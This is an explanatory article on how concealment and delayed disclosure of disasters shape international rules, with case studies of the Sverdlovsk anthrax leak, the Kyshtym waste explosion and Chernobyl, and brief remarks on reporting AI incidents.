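# Concealment and delayed disclosure of disasters and AI incidents, and their effect on international rules

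## How disasters change policy, and what hiding them does

Governments often adopt safety rules only after something has gone wrong. The explosion at the Soviet nuclear plant of Chernobyl in 1986 led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Basel III rules for banks. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think artificial intelligence (AI) could follow this pattern. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London policy institute Chatham House, they argue that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding agreement on AI close to impossible for now, and that a crisis could change this by making inaction worse than cooperation.

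A disaster can change a government's policy only if the government learns of it, and states and companies sometimes hide their accidents or admit them late. Moscow acknowledged the Chernobyl accident within three days, but took thirteen years to admit that the 1979 anthrax deaths in the city of Sverdlovsk came from a military leak. In 2026 the question of who knew what, and when, came up again over incidents with AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. Concealment means deliberately keeping an incident, its cause or its size from those outside the responsible organisation. It may weaken the political response to a danger, or strengthen it if the truth comes out and people resent having been lied to.

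### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He used it loosely to include disasters, symbols that caught on, and policymakers' personal experiences. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined the idea more precisely so that he could measure it, using earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

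Under Birkland's definition, the event must be sudden. Suddenness brings on what Anthony Downs (1972) called "alarmed discovery", the short period when people have just learned of a problem and have not yet reckoned what a solution would cost. The event must also be fairly rare, because people get used to recurring harm. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, suggests that the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill shocked Americans more in the Alaskan wilderness than it would have on an industrial coast with a long history of pollution. The event must also cause harm or be a sign of harm to come, so a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not) can qualify. Finally, the harm must fall on an identifiable place or community.

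The last condition is that the event must be "known to policy makers and the public virtually simultaneously", as quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that after natural disasters and industrial accidents, organised groups often try to expand or contain the issue. Those who hear first have a head start in containing it, because they can settle on an explanation, prepare a defence, or decide not to tell anyone else. Concealment gives them that head start. It doesn't affect the other conditions, because hiding an explosion doesn't change how sudden it was, how many people it killed or where it happened.

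Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. He calls his theory "entirely retrodictive", meaning that a researcher has to watch what follows an event, and he himself looked at the next two years. He has also retreated from what he calls his earlier, rather mechanistic account of how events teach lessons. An event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but it does not make policy by itself. The Exxon Valdez spill broke a years-long deadlock in Congress over oil pollution, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. A focusing event is a governance shock when it is strong enough, as this one was, to make states or legislatures adopt rules they had been resisting.

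DeLeo, Birkland and colleagues checked COVID-19 against the definition. The pandemic was harmful and relatively rare, but it was neither sudden nor confined to one place. It also failed the knowledge condition, because American health officials knew of the virus at least a week before the general public did. Congress still passed eleven laws in response by the third quarter of 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. A disaster can therefore lead to new laws even when officials learn of it first. But the officials' lead was short, so the case is weak evidence of what years of secrecy would do. The laws mostly paid for relief, and the study found little in them that would prevent another pandemic.

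### Policy windows

A new rule needs more than attention. Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that run more or less independently. The problem stream consists of issues competing for attention. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists draft, criticise and soften over years until they look workable and affordable. The politics stream includes the public mood, elections and the balance of power. Major change becomes possible when the streams meet, with people paying attention to a problem, a usable proposal ready, and those in office motivated to adopt it. Kingdon called this a policy window. Most such windows close before anyone uses them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis's *Multiple streams analysis* (2016).

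Attention to a problem moves on faster than anyone can draft a good proposal, so the proposal usually has to exist already. Its backers, whom the literature calls policy entrepreneurs, wait for a problem they can attach it to. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis define policy entrepreneurs by the time, energy and resources they put into changing the agenda. Wilkinson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI when they urge governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaty texts before any crisis.

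An accident may put a problem on the agenda, and even lead a government to draft a bill, without changing policy. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes later work that divides the policy window into an agenda window, in which a problem is matched with a proposal, and a decision window, in which the proposal has to survive vetoes, bargaining and the balance of votes between parties.

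Concealment changes when the problem becomes public. If an accident happens when a draft treaty is ready and governments are on speaking terms, but the news comes out ten years later, the draft may be forgotten and the governments hostile. A secret may also come out at a better moment than the one at which it began. Kingdon's framework gives no basis for predicting which is more likely. The framework is also biased towards open societies. Kingdon based it on the US federal government, and most of the countries in the studies that DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted for 2014 to 2022 are in Europe or North America, where the press and opposition can carry bad news to the public. The framework is harder to apply to states that control their newspapers.

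### From incident to agreement

At least six steps separate an accident from an international agreement: somebody detects the incident, traces it to a cause and discloses it; other people believe the account and pay attention to it; and governments respond. The order can vary, since news often gets out before anyone knows the cause. A failure at any step can stop the process. If each step had an 80% chance of success, independent of the others, only about 26% of incidents would complete all six (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26).

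A disaster can go undetected without anyone acting in bad faith. Ozone over Antarctica had been thinning for years before scientists reported the hole in 1985. The detection lag is the time between an incident and the responsible organisation learning of it. For AI, this lag may depend on what an organisation decides to look for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found no consistency in how people define, monitor or report AI incidents, so one company may log an event that another would not count.

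Governments can take months to say who caused an event that everyone can see. The WannaCry ransomware locked computers around the world in May 2017, but the United States did not publicly blame North Korea until December. Such delays matter because, as Signé notes, an event's effect on the policy agenda depends partly on how clear its causes and harms are.

Disclosure failed after the Chernobyl accident. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation before Moscow had announced anything. The disclosure lag is the time between the responsible organisation learning of an incident and telling someone else, so it can differ for each recipient. A company may tell a regulator within a day and the firm whose systems it damaged within a month, but never tell the public. Exposure occurs when someone other than the responsible organisation reveals a hidden incident, as the Swedes in effect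 did. A faulty AI model releases no fallout that other countries can measure, and outsiders will find AI incidents harder to expose if Wilkinson and colleagues are right that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail.

People may not believe the facts about a disaster even after they become public. Many people who had seen the COVID-19 case counts did not accept them. News of the pandemic came with a flood of misinformation and partisan quarrelling, which *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats as a feature of the event itself.

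Lawmakers have limited attention, so one disaster can delay their response to another. DeLeo and colleagues record that between March and June 2020 the US House and Senate held three series of votes, all on COVID-19, and put off their other legislative business until late in the year. Congress would have had to delay its response to an industrial accident that April, however serious the accident was.

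The last step that can fail is the response. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to deep conflict, in which each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem, partly to crowd out the other's. International agreement is harder still, because several governments have to be ready to respond at about the same time. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to reforms in the United States but no treaty, because the damage stayed inside one country and its own regulator could deal with it. Governments have not yet settled which AI incidents they should raise with one another. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) found no earlier work that had tested such criteria on real incidents to see whether they caught the ones they should.

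### Forms of concealment

People use "cover-up" to describe several kinds of behaviour that do different damage. Suppose a chemical plant leaks gas one night and makes people in the next town ill.

The managers might tell the town that no gas escaped. Flat denial blocks disclosure entirely, but a single independent measurement can refute it. They might instead delay, saying nothing for six months and then publishing a full and honest account. The town eventually learns the facts, but during those six months the sick go without the right treatment and neighbouring works keep running the same faulty valve.

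The managers might instead admit that people fell ill but blame a batch of bad food. A false cause holds up better than a denial because it explains what everyone can see. It also misdirects the response, so the town gets stricter food inspection and the valve stays as it was. Partial disclosure, in which the managers admit the leak but understate how much gas escaped, is the hardest to judge because honest first reports of accidents are often incomplete too. An outsider may be unable to tell caution from deceit until much later. Officials can also understate a danger that is already widely known. DeLeo and colleagues cite reporting that President Trump knew fairly early how serious the pandemic was and played it down.

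The remaining possibility is that the gas alarm was broken and nobody at the works knew. The town is no better off, but this is not concealment. It lengthens the detection lag but not the disclosure lag. Distinguishing ignorance from concealment usually takes internal records such as alarm logs, messages and minutes, which the organisation under suspicion holds. If a reporting rule's deadline runs from when an organisation learns of an incident, the organisation has a reason not to look closely for incidents.

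### Does hiding a disaster weaken the response or strengthen it?

There are two expectations, and both have something going for them.

One effect of concealment is that it weakens the policy response. Birkland points out that opponents of change gain by slowing things down after an event, until people are less alarmed and start to consider costs. Concealment gives these opponents the same delay without their having to argue for it. By the time the facts emerge, the wreckage has gone, witnesses have moved away or died, and the officials responsible may have retired. A later government can say, sometimes truthfully, that it fixed the fault long ago.

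The other expectation is that exposure adds anger to alarm. If a newspaper reveals a ten-year-old accident, the public and most policymakers learn of it on the same day, which the concealment had prevented. Exposure also shifts blame. DeLeo and colleagues observe that when an event seems unforeseeable, the people responsible can put it down to chance. They can hardly say that of a cover-up, because somebody decided on it. A revelation may even change policy without an accident. IAPP's *AI risks are here* (2026), a report from a privacy professionals' conference in Dublin, reports that the industry strategist Simon MacDougall named the Snowden leaks about mass surveillance alongside the sinking of the Titanic as shocks that moved regulation. A conference speech is weak evidence for a causal claim, but the Snowden example fits the idea that people react to the hiding as well as to the harm.

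These expectations make different predictions. If concealment weakens the policy response, then among accidents of similar size, those that took longer to be disclosed to the public should lead to later and weaker rules. If exposure strengthens the response, hidden accidents that come out should lead to stronger rules than accidents promptly admitted. The difference should be clearest in rules about reporting, since silence is what people were angry about. A single case can fit both predictions if the response comes years late but is stronger. Size complicates the comparison because very large accidents are hard to hide for long and would have drawn a strong response anyway.

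### The missing cases

Historical evidence is a poor basis for deciding between the two, because it leaves out incidents that were successfully hidden. Historians can study only the cover-ups that failed, and careful archival work cannot fully correct for this.

Comparing only the known cases can be very misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose organisations promptly admit 100 accidents, and 25 of these lead to new rules. They hide another 100, of which 20 come to light and 10 lead to new rules. A historian comparing the known cases would find that half of the exposed accidents changed the rules, against a quarter of the admitted ones, and conclude that cover-ups backfire. But only 10 of the 100 hidden accidents changed the rules. At these rates, concealment would lead to more new rules than admission only if more than half of hidden accidents came to light, and nobody knows the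 true share.

The exposed cases are also unrepresentative of the hidden ones. An accident is more likely to come out if it killed many people, crossed a border, left physical traces or happened where journalists could work, and several of these factors would strengthen the policy response by themselves. The choice of cases adds to this bias, because writers on crises and policy tend to start from events that everybody remembers. Wilkinson and colleagues, for example, draw their lessons from the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19, none of which anyone could have kept secret for long. Studying such events is a sensible way to learn how governments behave once they know about a crisis, but it cannot show how often they never find out. Near misses are probably the worst covered, since they leave no victims to ask questions.

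## Sverdlovsk, 1979 to 2001: an anthrax leak admitted thirteen years late

In April 1979, a cloud of anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. At least 66 people died. Anthrax is a bacterial disease mainly of livestock, but inhaled spores can kill people, and both superpowers had tried to turn it into a weapon. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines then ran for several hours.

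The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. An honest account of the accident might therefore have meant admitting a breach of the treaty. No Soviet or Russian leader gave such an account until 1992.

### The tainted-meat story

The authorities in Sverdlovsk hid the cause of the outbreak but responded to it publicly. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes a large and fairly open public health campaign. After doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April, clinics offered vaccination to 59,000 people, about 80% of whom received it. Posters and newspapers warned against uninspected meat, and officials at checkpoints burned any they found in vehicles entering the city from the south. Fire brigades also washed buildings and trees in the worst-hit district, which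 is hard to explain if contaminated meat was the source.

News of the accident reached the West through *Possev*, a magazine that an anti-Soviet émigré group published in Frankfurt. Its first report, in October 1979, put the accident in the wrong city, Novosibirsk. By January 1980 it had the right city and month, and reported an explosion at a military settlement and about a thousand deaths. The exiled Soviet biochemist Zhores Medvedev compared the newspaper stories that followed and concluded, in *Russian germ war fiasco* (1980), that most of them repeated *Possev*, often without naming it. American intelligence analysts had better evidence. They went back to satellite images and intercepts from the spring of 1979 and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, as Wampler and Blanton recount in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (2001).

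On 17 March 1980, four days before the convention's first review conference was due to close in Geneva, the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviet reply came on 20 March, and the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980) gives its text. The Foreign Ministry described an "ordinary outbreak" among animals, which had spread to people who ate meat sold without veterinary checks, and accused Washington of trying to discredit the treaty. The Soviet official who delivered the reply also complained that the American questions had appeared in the press within a day. A State Department spokesman at first called the explanation "plausible", as Time reported in *Infected meat or a weapon?*, but senior officials later said they were not satisfied.

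### Why some Western scientists believed it

For six years Moscow added little to this account. Then in August 1986 Soviet officials let Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government on the outbreak, meet four of the doctors who had dealt with it. In April 1988 three Soviet medical officials presented the case in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, to more than 200 scientists and arms-control specialists.

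The doctors now had a detailed story, which Meselson set out in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988). They said a plant in the town of Aramil had failed to sterilise a 29-ton batch of bone meal. Farmers bought it as feed from 25 March, animals fell ill from 29 March, and their owners slaughtered them and sold the meat privately. The doctors counted 96 human cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin. Sixty-four patients died, all from the intestinal form. The doctors showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines, and said few children fell ill because families saved scarce meat for whoever did the heaviest work.

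Meselson judged the account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence favoured it. Anthrax was endemic in the region, livestock had died, and a Soviet legal journal had reported the conviction of two people for selling infected meat, all of which supported the account. The émigré reports had been wrong about the number of deaths and at first about the city. The US government had also lost credibility by claiming that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a claim that Meselson and other scientists had largely discredited.

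The length of the outbreak also seemed to be evidence against a leak. Medvedev had argued in 1980 that inhaled anthrax develops within hours and kills within two or three days, so a single cloud could not have caused deaths over a month. American analysts also had difficulty explaining the later deaths, and supposed that a first wave of victims had inhaled spores and a later wave had eaten contaminated beef.

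US intelligence was right about the leak but would not release its evidence. *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a 1988 internal memo by Major General David Einsel, listed facts that did not fit the meat story. About two-thirds of the victims were men, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. That pattern suggested that people had caught the disease at work rather than from food at home. The whole Soviet Union normally had about seventeen cases of intestinal anthrax a year. The memo was secret, so scientists outside government had to choose between a detailed Soviet account and an American one they could not check.

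Soviet leaders had trouble abandoning the official story even when some of them wanted to. Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) draws on internal Kremlin papers. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and exchanging some information. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict all of Moscow's statements that it had never had biological weapons. The ministry backed down the next day. By May 1990, Britain and the United States had an account of the wider programme from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik. They protested that month, but only privately.

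### The admission of 1992

Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979 and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about the outbreak. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he told President George Bush that the American charge was correct. In May a Moscow newspaper quoted him saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". When he was asked why he had kept quiet for so long, his first answer was that nobody had asked him.

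The Russian state never fully endorsed this account. Yeltsin had set up a committee to oversee biological and chemical disarmament, and its chairman publicly doubted that the infection came from the military site. In 1998 Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general in the defence ministry, was still denying that it had. He said he had modelled three explanations on a computer, and that the highest-scoring one was sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute.

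The admission nevertheless helped outsiders check the facts. In April 1992 Yeltsin signed a law promising pensions to the victims' families. Officials needed a list of the dead to carry it out, so they compiled one from KGB records. A member of parliament gave the list to Meselson, who brought a team to the city that June and again in August 1993.

### How the 1994 study found the source

The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to identify the patients from other sources. They checked the 68 names on the pension list against 61 legible gravestones in the cemetery's section for anthrax victims, the notes of pathologists who had done 42 autopsies, and surviving hospital lists of about 110 patients. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their families, about where each patient had been in the days before falling ill.

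The researchers removed three names because re-examined tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man from the autopsy notes. That left 66 deaths. With 11 survivors, the study covers 77 patients, 55 of them men. It may miss some milder cases, but the agreement between the sources suggests that the study includes most or all of the dead, and rules out the early rumours of a thousand deaths.

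The team knew both the home and workplace of 66 of the 77 patients (the number of deaths was also 66, by coincidence). They marked where each of the 66 had probably been during working hours in the first week of April. Fifty-seven of the marks were in a strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more patients worked elsewhere but lived in the strip.

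Nine of the patients neither lived nor regularly worked in the affected part of the city. Five of them had attended army reserve classes at Compound 32, a base next to Compound 19. The classes began at 8.30 on Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening. They must have been exposed to the spores there during the daytime, that day or soon after.

The researchers then obtained wind records from the airport. Between the start of the classes and the first illness, on 4 April, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, when it came from the north between 4 a.m. and 7 p.m. Fewer than 2% of the reports from the rest of the month recorded wind from that direction.

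Sheep and cattle also died of anthrax in six villages along the strip's extended axis, up to 50 kilometres from the compound. In Abramovo, the farthest village, seven sheep and a cow died or had to be slaughtered.

Meat could not explain why the cases lined up with one day's wind. Customers carry meat home to wherever they live, so the cases should have followed markets and households. If the Soviet account were right, animals would also have fallen ill before people, but the earliest livestock deaths for which the team found a documented diagnosis came on 5 April, a day after the first human case. In 1993, Russian pathologists who had kept tissue from the autopsies published evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores.

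The date of the leak also explained why the outbreak lasted so long. If everyone breathed in spores on 2 April, the slowest fatal case took 43 days to develop, and nine or ten days was most common. Experiments on monkeys had already shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks.

The researchers could not determine what Compound 19 had been doing with anthrax. The treaty allows defensive research, such as work on vaccines, so the size of the leak mattered. They estimated it from the deaths at a workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind, where about 2% of the workers died. They assumed that inhaling 8,000 spores would kill half of the people exposed. Because people vary greatly in susceptibility, they assumed that inhaling about nine would kill 2%. For each worker to inhale nine, the compound would have had to release some four billion spores, which weigh a few milligrams. Other assumptions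 about susceptibility gave a figure 150 times larger, or nearly a gram.

The US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated that up to ten kilograms of spores escaped, at least ten thousand times the lower estimates of a gram or less. American weapons experts ridiculed the lower figures, and Ken Alibek, a defector from the Soviet programme, said that the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale. The amount mattered because a defensive laboratory might have leaked a gram, but a leak of kilograms would point to a weapons plant. Fifteen years after the leak, scientists had used a map of the victims to prove where the spores came from, but the map could not prove a breach of the treaty.

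### What governments agreed

Much of governments' work to strengthen the convention came before Yeltsin's admission. The 1980 review conference, which closed the day after the Soviet reply, accepted the idea of calling experts together to discuss a suspected breach. The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) describes how the 1986 and 1991 conferences turned this into a procedure that lets any member ask for clarification.

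In 1986 the members also agreed to exchange information on certain high-security laboratories and biological defence sites, and on unusual outbreaks of disease. The second item closely fits the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which Moscow had not reported to the World Health Organization. The exchange was a political promise with no inspections. Under the exchange, the Soviet Union listed a military research institute with a facility in Sverdlovsk in October 1987, according to a cable from the US State Department (1988). The Defense Intelligence Agency had complained the year before that Moscow had never acknowledged the site. The Soviet Union also declared that the facility held no pathogens, which nobody abroad could verify.

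Suspicion therefore had some effect on the rules while the Soviet government was still denying the leak. It is hard to say how much of this was due to Sverdlovsk, because the yellow rain dispute and Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness also influenced the rules during the same period.

In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia issued a joint statement, the clearest product of the new Russian candour. Russia confirmed that it was ending the offensive programme it had inherited, and the three governments agreed to visit one another's biological sites, beginning with civilian ones. Visits took place in 1993 and 1994, but the governments then failed to agree on terms for entering military sites, and the process gradually ended in the mid-1990s. Russia never opened Compound 19 under the arrangement. When the *Science* study came out in November 1994, American scientists suspected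 that the compound was still operating, according to The Moscow Times's *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

Efforts to give the whole convention an inspection system lasted longer. The 1991 conference, also held before the admission, had asked experts to study the question, and in 1995 member states began negotiating a binding protocol. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiators argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose defence secrets and drug companies' trade secrets. The talks then ended, and NTI, an American organisation working on nuclear and biological threats, describes the convention as having no formal verification regime.

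### Why a late admission moved so little

By 1992 nothing more could be done about the outbreak, since the last patient had fallen ill in May 1979. Journalists could photograph graves, but there were no patients in hospital and no relatives waiting for news. The Soviet government that had lied about the leak no longer existed, and Yeltsin could blame the KGB and the Soviet military. Western leaders who wanted his reforms to succeed had little reason to humiliate him.

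The admission also failed Birkland's condition that the public and policymakers learn of an event at the same time. American officials had believed in the leak since 1980 and had said so publicly for years, and Yeltsin confirmed that they had been right. People who had accepted the charge learned little, while those who had doubted it had to change their minds about a twelve-year-old argument. The alarm that usually follows a disaster had already come in March 1980, when nobody could prove what had happened.

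An old revelation can still change policy if the danger it concerns continues. The tobacco industry's internal documents were decades old when they came out in the 1990s, but cigarettes were still killing people, and the documents helped to change policy. In 1992 the nearest equivalent to that continuing danger was the Soviet weapons programme. Yeltsin said its laboratories had moved to another region after the accident and carried on. His admissions about the current programme influenced governments more than his admission about 1979. The joint statement dealt with that programme and would have made sense even without the leak.

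Other causes, most obviously Cold War hostility, could account for the same result. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had wrecked relations three months before the American query, which helps explain why neither side would investigate jointly in 1980. But hostility does not explain why the 1992 statement failed, since the three governments that signed it were on good terms, and it did not prevent the information exchange of 1986.

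A stronger rival explanation is that it is hard to verify that biological work is peaceful. Medvedev had pointed out that making anthrax vaccine involves growing the bacteria in quantity, so finding a fermenter does not prove that a site is making weapons. Inspectors would have faced this problem even if Moscow had admitted the leak in April 1979.

Yeltsin's late admission probably did not doom the protocol, because even an anthrax attack that everyone learned of at once did not win American support for it. In autumn 2001, weeks after Washington rejected the protocol, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. The letters infected 22 people and killed five (Medical Xpress, 2016). In December the United States, whose consent the protocol needed, still tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference broke up without agreement. The comparison is imperfect,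 because the letters looked like the work of a terrorist or a lone scientist, and a treaty between states is not an obvious defence against either.

Concealment did, however, make verification harder. In April 1979 inspectors could have taken samples from the vents, examined the equipment and questioned the staff. In September 1990 the CIA warned that recent cleaning at the site might prevent a thorough investigation, and by 1992 the KGB had taken the hospital records. The dispute over whether grams or kilograms of anthrax were released arose partly because investigators arrived so late.

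### Kyshtym, 1957: a disaster the CIA also kept quiet

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a nuclear weapons plant near Kyshtym, about 100 kilometres south of Sverdlovsk. The accident breached no treaty, so it shows the effect of delay when a government has no violation to hide. The Soviet Union admitted it in June 1989, nearly 32 years later. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* reported that the explosion had contaminated about 400 square miles and forced 10,000 people to leave.

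Medvedev had revealed the explosion long before, in *Two decades of dissidence* (1976), a *New Scientist* essay on the politics of Soviet science. He mentioned in passing that buried nuclear waste in the Urals had exploded "like a violent volcano", and wrote that the fallout had affected tens of thousands of people and killed hundreds. He gave the year as 1958 and blamed nuclear reactions in the waste. Sir John Hill, head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as rubbish.

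Medvedev then searched Soviet ecology journals for studies of radioactive plants and animals, and used the species they mentioned to locate the contaminated land. A team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee reviewed more than 150 such articles and agreed in 1979 that a large contaminated area existed. Physicists still doubted his explanation of the cause. As late as 1982, Soran and Stillman wrote in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, produced at Los Alamos for the US Department of Energy, that they were in "complete disagreement" with Medvedev about a waste accident. They blamed years of careless dumping into a local river and fumes from a chemical plant, but conceded that chemicals in a dried-up waste pond might have exploded, which was close to the truth. Medvedev was right to blame the waste, but the official Soviet account described a chemical explosion in a waste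 tank, not the nuclear reaction he had proposed.

The CIA could have helped him, since its first report of an accident dated from May 1958, when Soviet visitors to the Brussels world's fair said that people throughout their country knew of it. The agency published nothing until an anti-nuclear group used the Freedom of Information Act in 1977. It then released 14 documents and withheld 15, according to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*. The following year, a panel of advisers suggested publishing an unclassified account to correct what they saw as exaggerated stories. An official advised the director against it in an internal memo, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), noting that Americans were arguing fiercely about nuclear power and waste and the agency could be drawn into the dispute.

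The CIA knew that something serious had happened but misjudged what it was. The official also called an explosion in a waste store "scientifically incredible", so that memo does not prove, as is sometimes claimed, that the agency knew the truth and buried it. Still, the agency had evidence that would have made Medvedev harder to dismiss, and it did not publish it despite its rivalry with Moscow, which suggests that even a hostile government may have its own reasons for keeping another state's secret.

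No one has linked any new international rules to the 1989 admission of the Kyshtym accident. The IAEA circulated an account by Soviet specialists, *Report On a Radiological Accident in the Southern Urals*, but Chernobyl had already prompted governments to agree on nuclear accident rules, so Kyshtym had less to add. The case is therefore poor evidence about the effect of lateness alone, although Chernobyl could prompt those rules first only because Moscow had kept Kyshtym secret for so long.

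The explosion may have changed policy much sooner, through the people who knew of it. Medvedev wrote that Soviet doctors had been unable to treat the victims properly, partly because the state had suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Nikita Khrushchev protected. By Medvedev's account, the accident so shocked the country's nuclear physicists that they forced the government to permit genetics again in medicine and radiation research, and their opposition to nuclear tests in the atmosphere helped end them. This is one dissident's version, and the test ban had many other causes. But the physicists, on whom the government depended, learned of the disaster while its victims were still in hospital.

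## Chernobyl, 1986: a silence broken within three days

The physical evidence of the two disasters in the Urals stayed inside the Soviet Union, but in April 1986 the wind carried radioactive material from Chernobyl to Sweden within two days of the accident. Five months later, governments adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents.

### From the explosion to the announcement

At about 1.23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April, Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of its electrical supply. Soviet leaders did not know at first how serious this was. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), the National Security Archive's collection of Soviet and American documents, describes the energy ministry's first report to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. It stated that the fire was out by 3.30 a.m. and that nobody needed to leave Pripyat, the city where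 the plant's workers lived. According to Higginbotham, in *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4*, the plant director's own report later that morning greatly understated the radiation. The Politburo got a truer picture only after senior officials had flown to the site. Part of the delay therefore arose because Moscow was late to learn how serious the accident was, although people at the plant had reasons to make it look small.

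At 8 p.m. on Saturday, Ukrainian ministers secretly ordered preparations to evacuate Pripyat with 1,125 buses from Kyiv and the surrounding area. The evacuation began on Sunday afternoon, about 36 hours after the explosion, but the government still told the rest of the country nothing.

The Politburo discussed the accident on 28 April. According to its minutes, in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986), the KGB chief, Viktor Chebrikov, said that "only a small circle of people know about the accident". Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted a public statement quickly, and several colleagues agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the explosion and the radioactive cloud anyway.

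At about 7.30 that morning, radiation detectors at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant, more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl, had reacted to an employee's shoes, according to the Kyiv Post's *The discovery*. The managers feared that their own plant was leaking and sent hundreds of staff away. By about 3.30 p.m. the Swedes had ruled out Forsmark as the source, according to *Accident and immediate consequences*, a timeline by the anti-nuclear group WISE. Sweden spent the day asking Moscow for information.

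That evening the Soviet news agency TASS issued a 44-word statement. It acknowledged damage to a reactor at Chernobyl and said the victims were getting help and the government had set up a commission. *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident* (Christensen, 1986) reported that TASS also called the accident the country's first, although Kyshtym had happened earlier, and that it listed 2,300 accidents and faults at American plants.

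The Swedish questions may not have forced this announcement. The minutes of 28 April do not mention Sweden, so the Politburo may have decided to speak before the questions reached it. In July, however, Gorbachev asked his officials why they had first heard of the cloud from the Swedes. In either case, Moscow had little choice because, as Dobrynin had argued, foreign governments were bound to detect the fallout.

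### How the fallout gave the accident away

Swedish scientists needed only hours to work out roughly where the radiation came from. Jensen and Lindhe describe the methods in *Monitoring the fallout*. Early measurements by defence researchers showed that the source was a reactor accident, not a bomb test. Meteorologists already calculated every day where the air over Sweden had come from, and that morning they traced it back towards Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. The scientists first suspected the wrong plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, because it was closer, but they had correctly identified the Soviet Union as the source, which was enough to put questions to Moscow.

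They could do this because Sweden had set up about 25 stations in the late 1950s to measure fallout from nuclear weapons tests, and its defence institute routinely sampled the air. Fallout can alert other countries to an accident only if someone measures it and reports the results. A Swedish official told reporters that Finland had found even higher concentrations on the Sunday, but the search for the source began with the alarm at Forsmark.

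American intelligence would have been a poor substitute for the Swedish readings. According to a declassified memo cited in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), the CIA learned of the accident only on 28 April, first from Sweden and then from the Soviet announcement. For two days its analysts had missed both the reactor explosion and the evacuation of a city. By 30 April, police informants in three Ukrainian cities were reporting talk of up to 600 deaths. Such rumours would probably have got out eventually, but the Soviet government could have denied them much more easily than readings from Swedish instruments.

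The Soviet government continued to hide what it knew about why the reactor had exploded and how many people were ill, neither of which could be determined from the fallout.

### What Moscow still kept secret

On 29 April the Politburo heard that the situation at the plant was "catastrophic" and the reactor practically destroyed, according to one member's diary (Vorotnikov, 1986, *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes*). The public had only the TASS announcement. On 1 May crowds marched through Kyiv in the usual May Day parade, a day after contaminated river water had reached the city. Gorbachev first spoke publicly about the accident on 14 May, in a 25-minute television address that ended 18 days of silence, according to Time's *Gorbachev Goes on the Offensive*. He said the worst was over and accused the West of lying about the accident.

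By then foreigners disbelieved even the true parts of the Soviet account. The official figure of two deaths was correct for the first day, but American analysts called it "preposterous" and thought that about a hundred people had been near the reactor.

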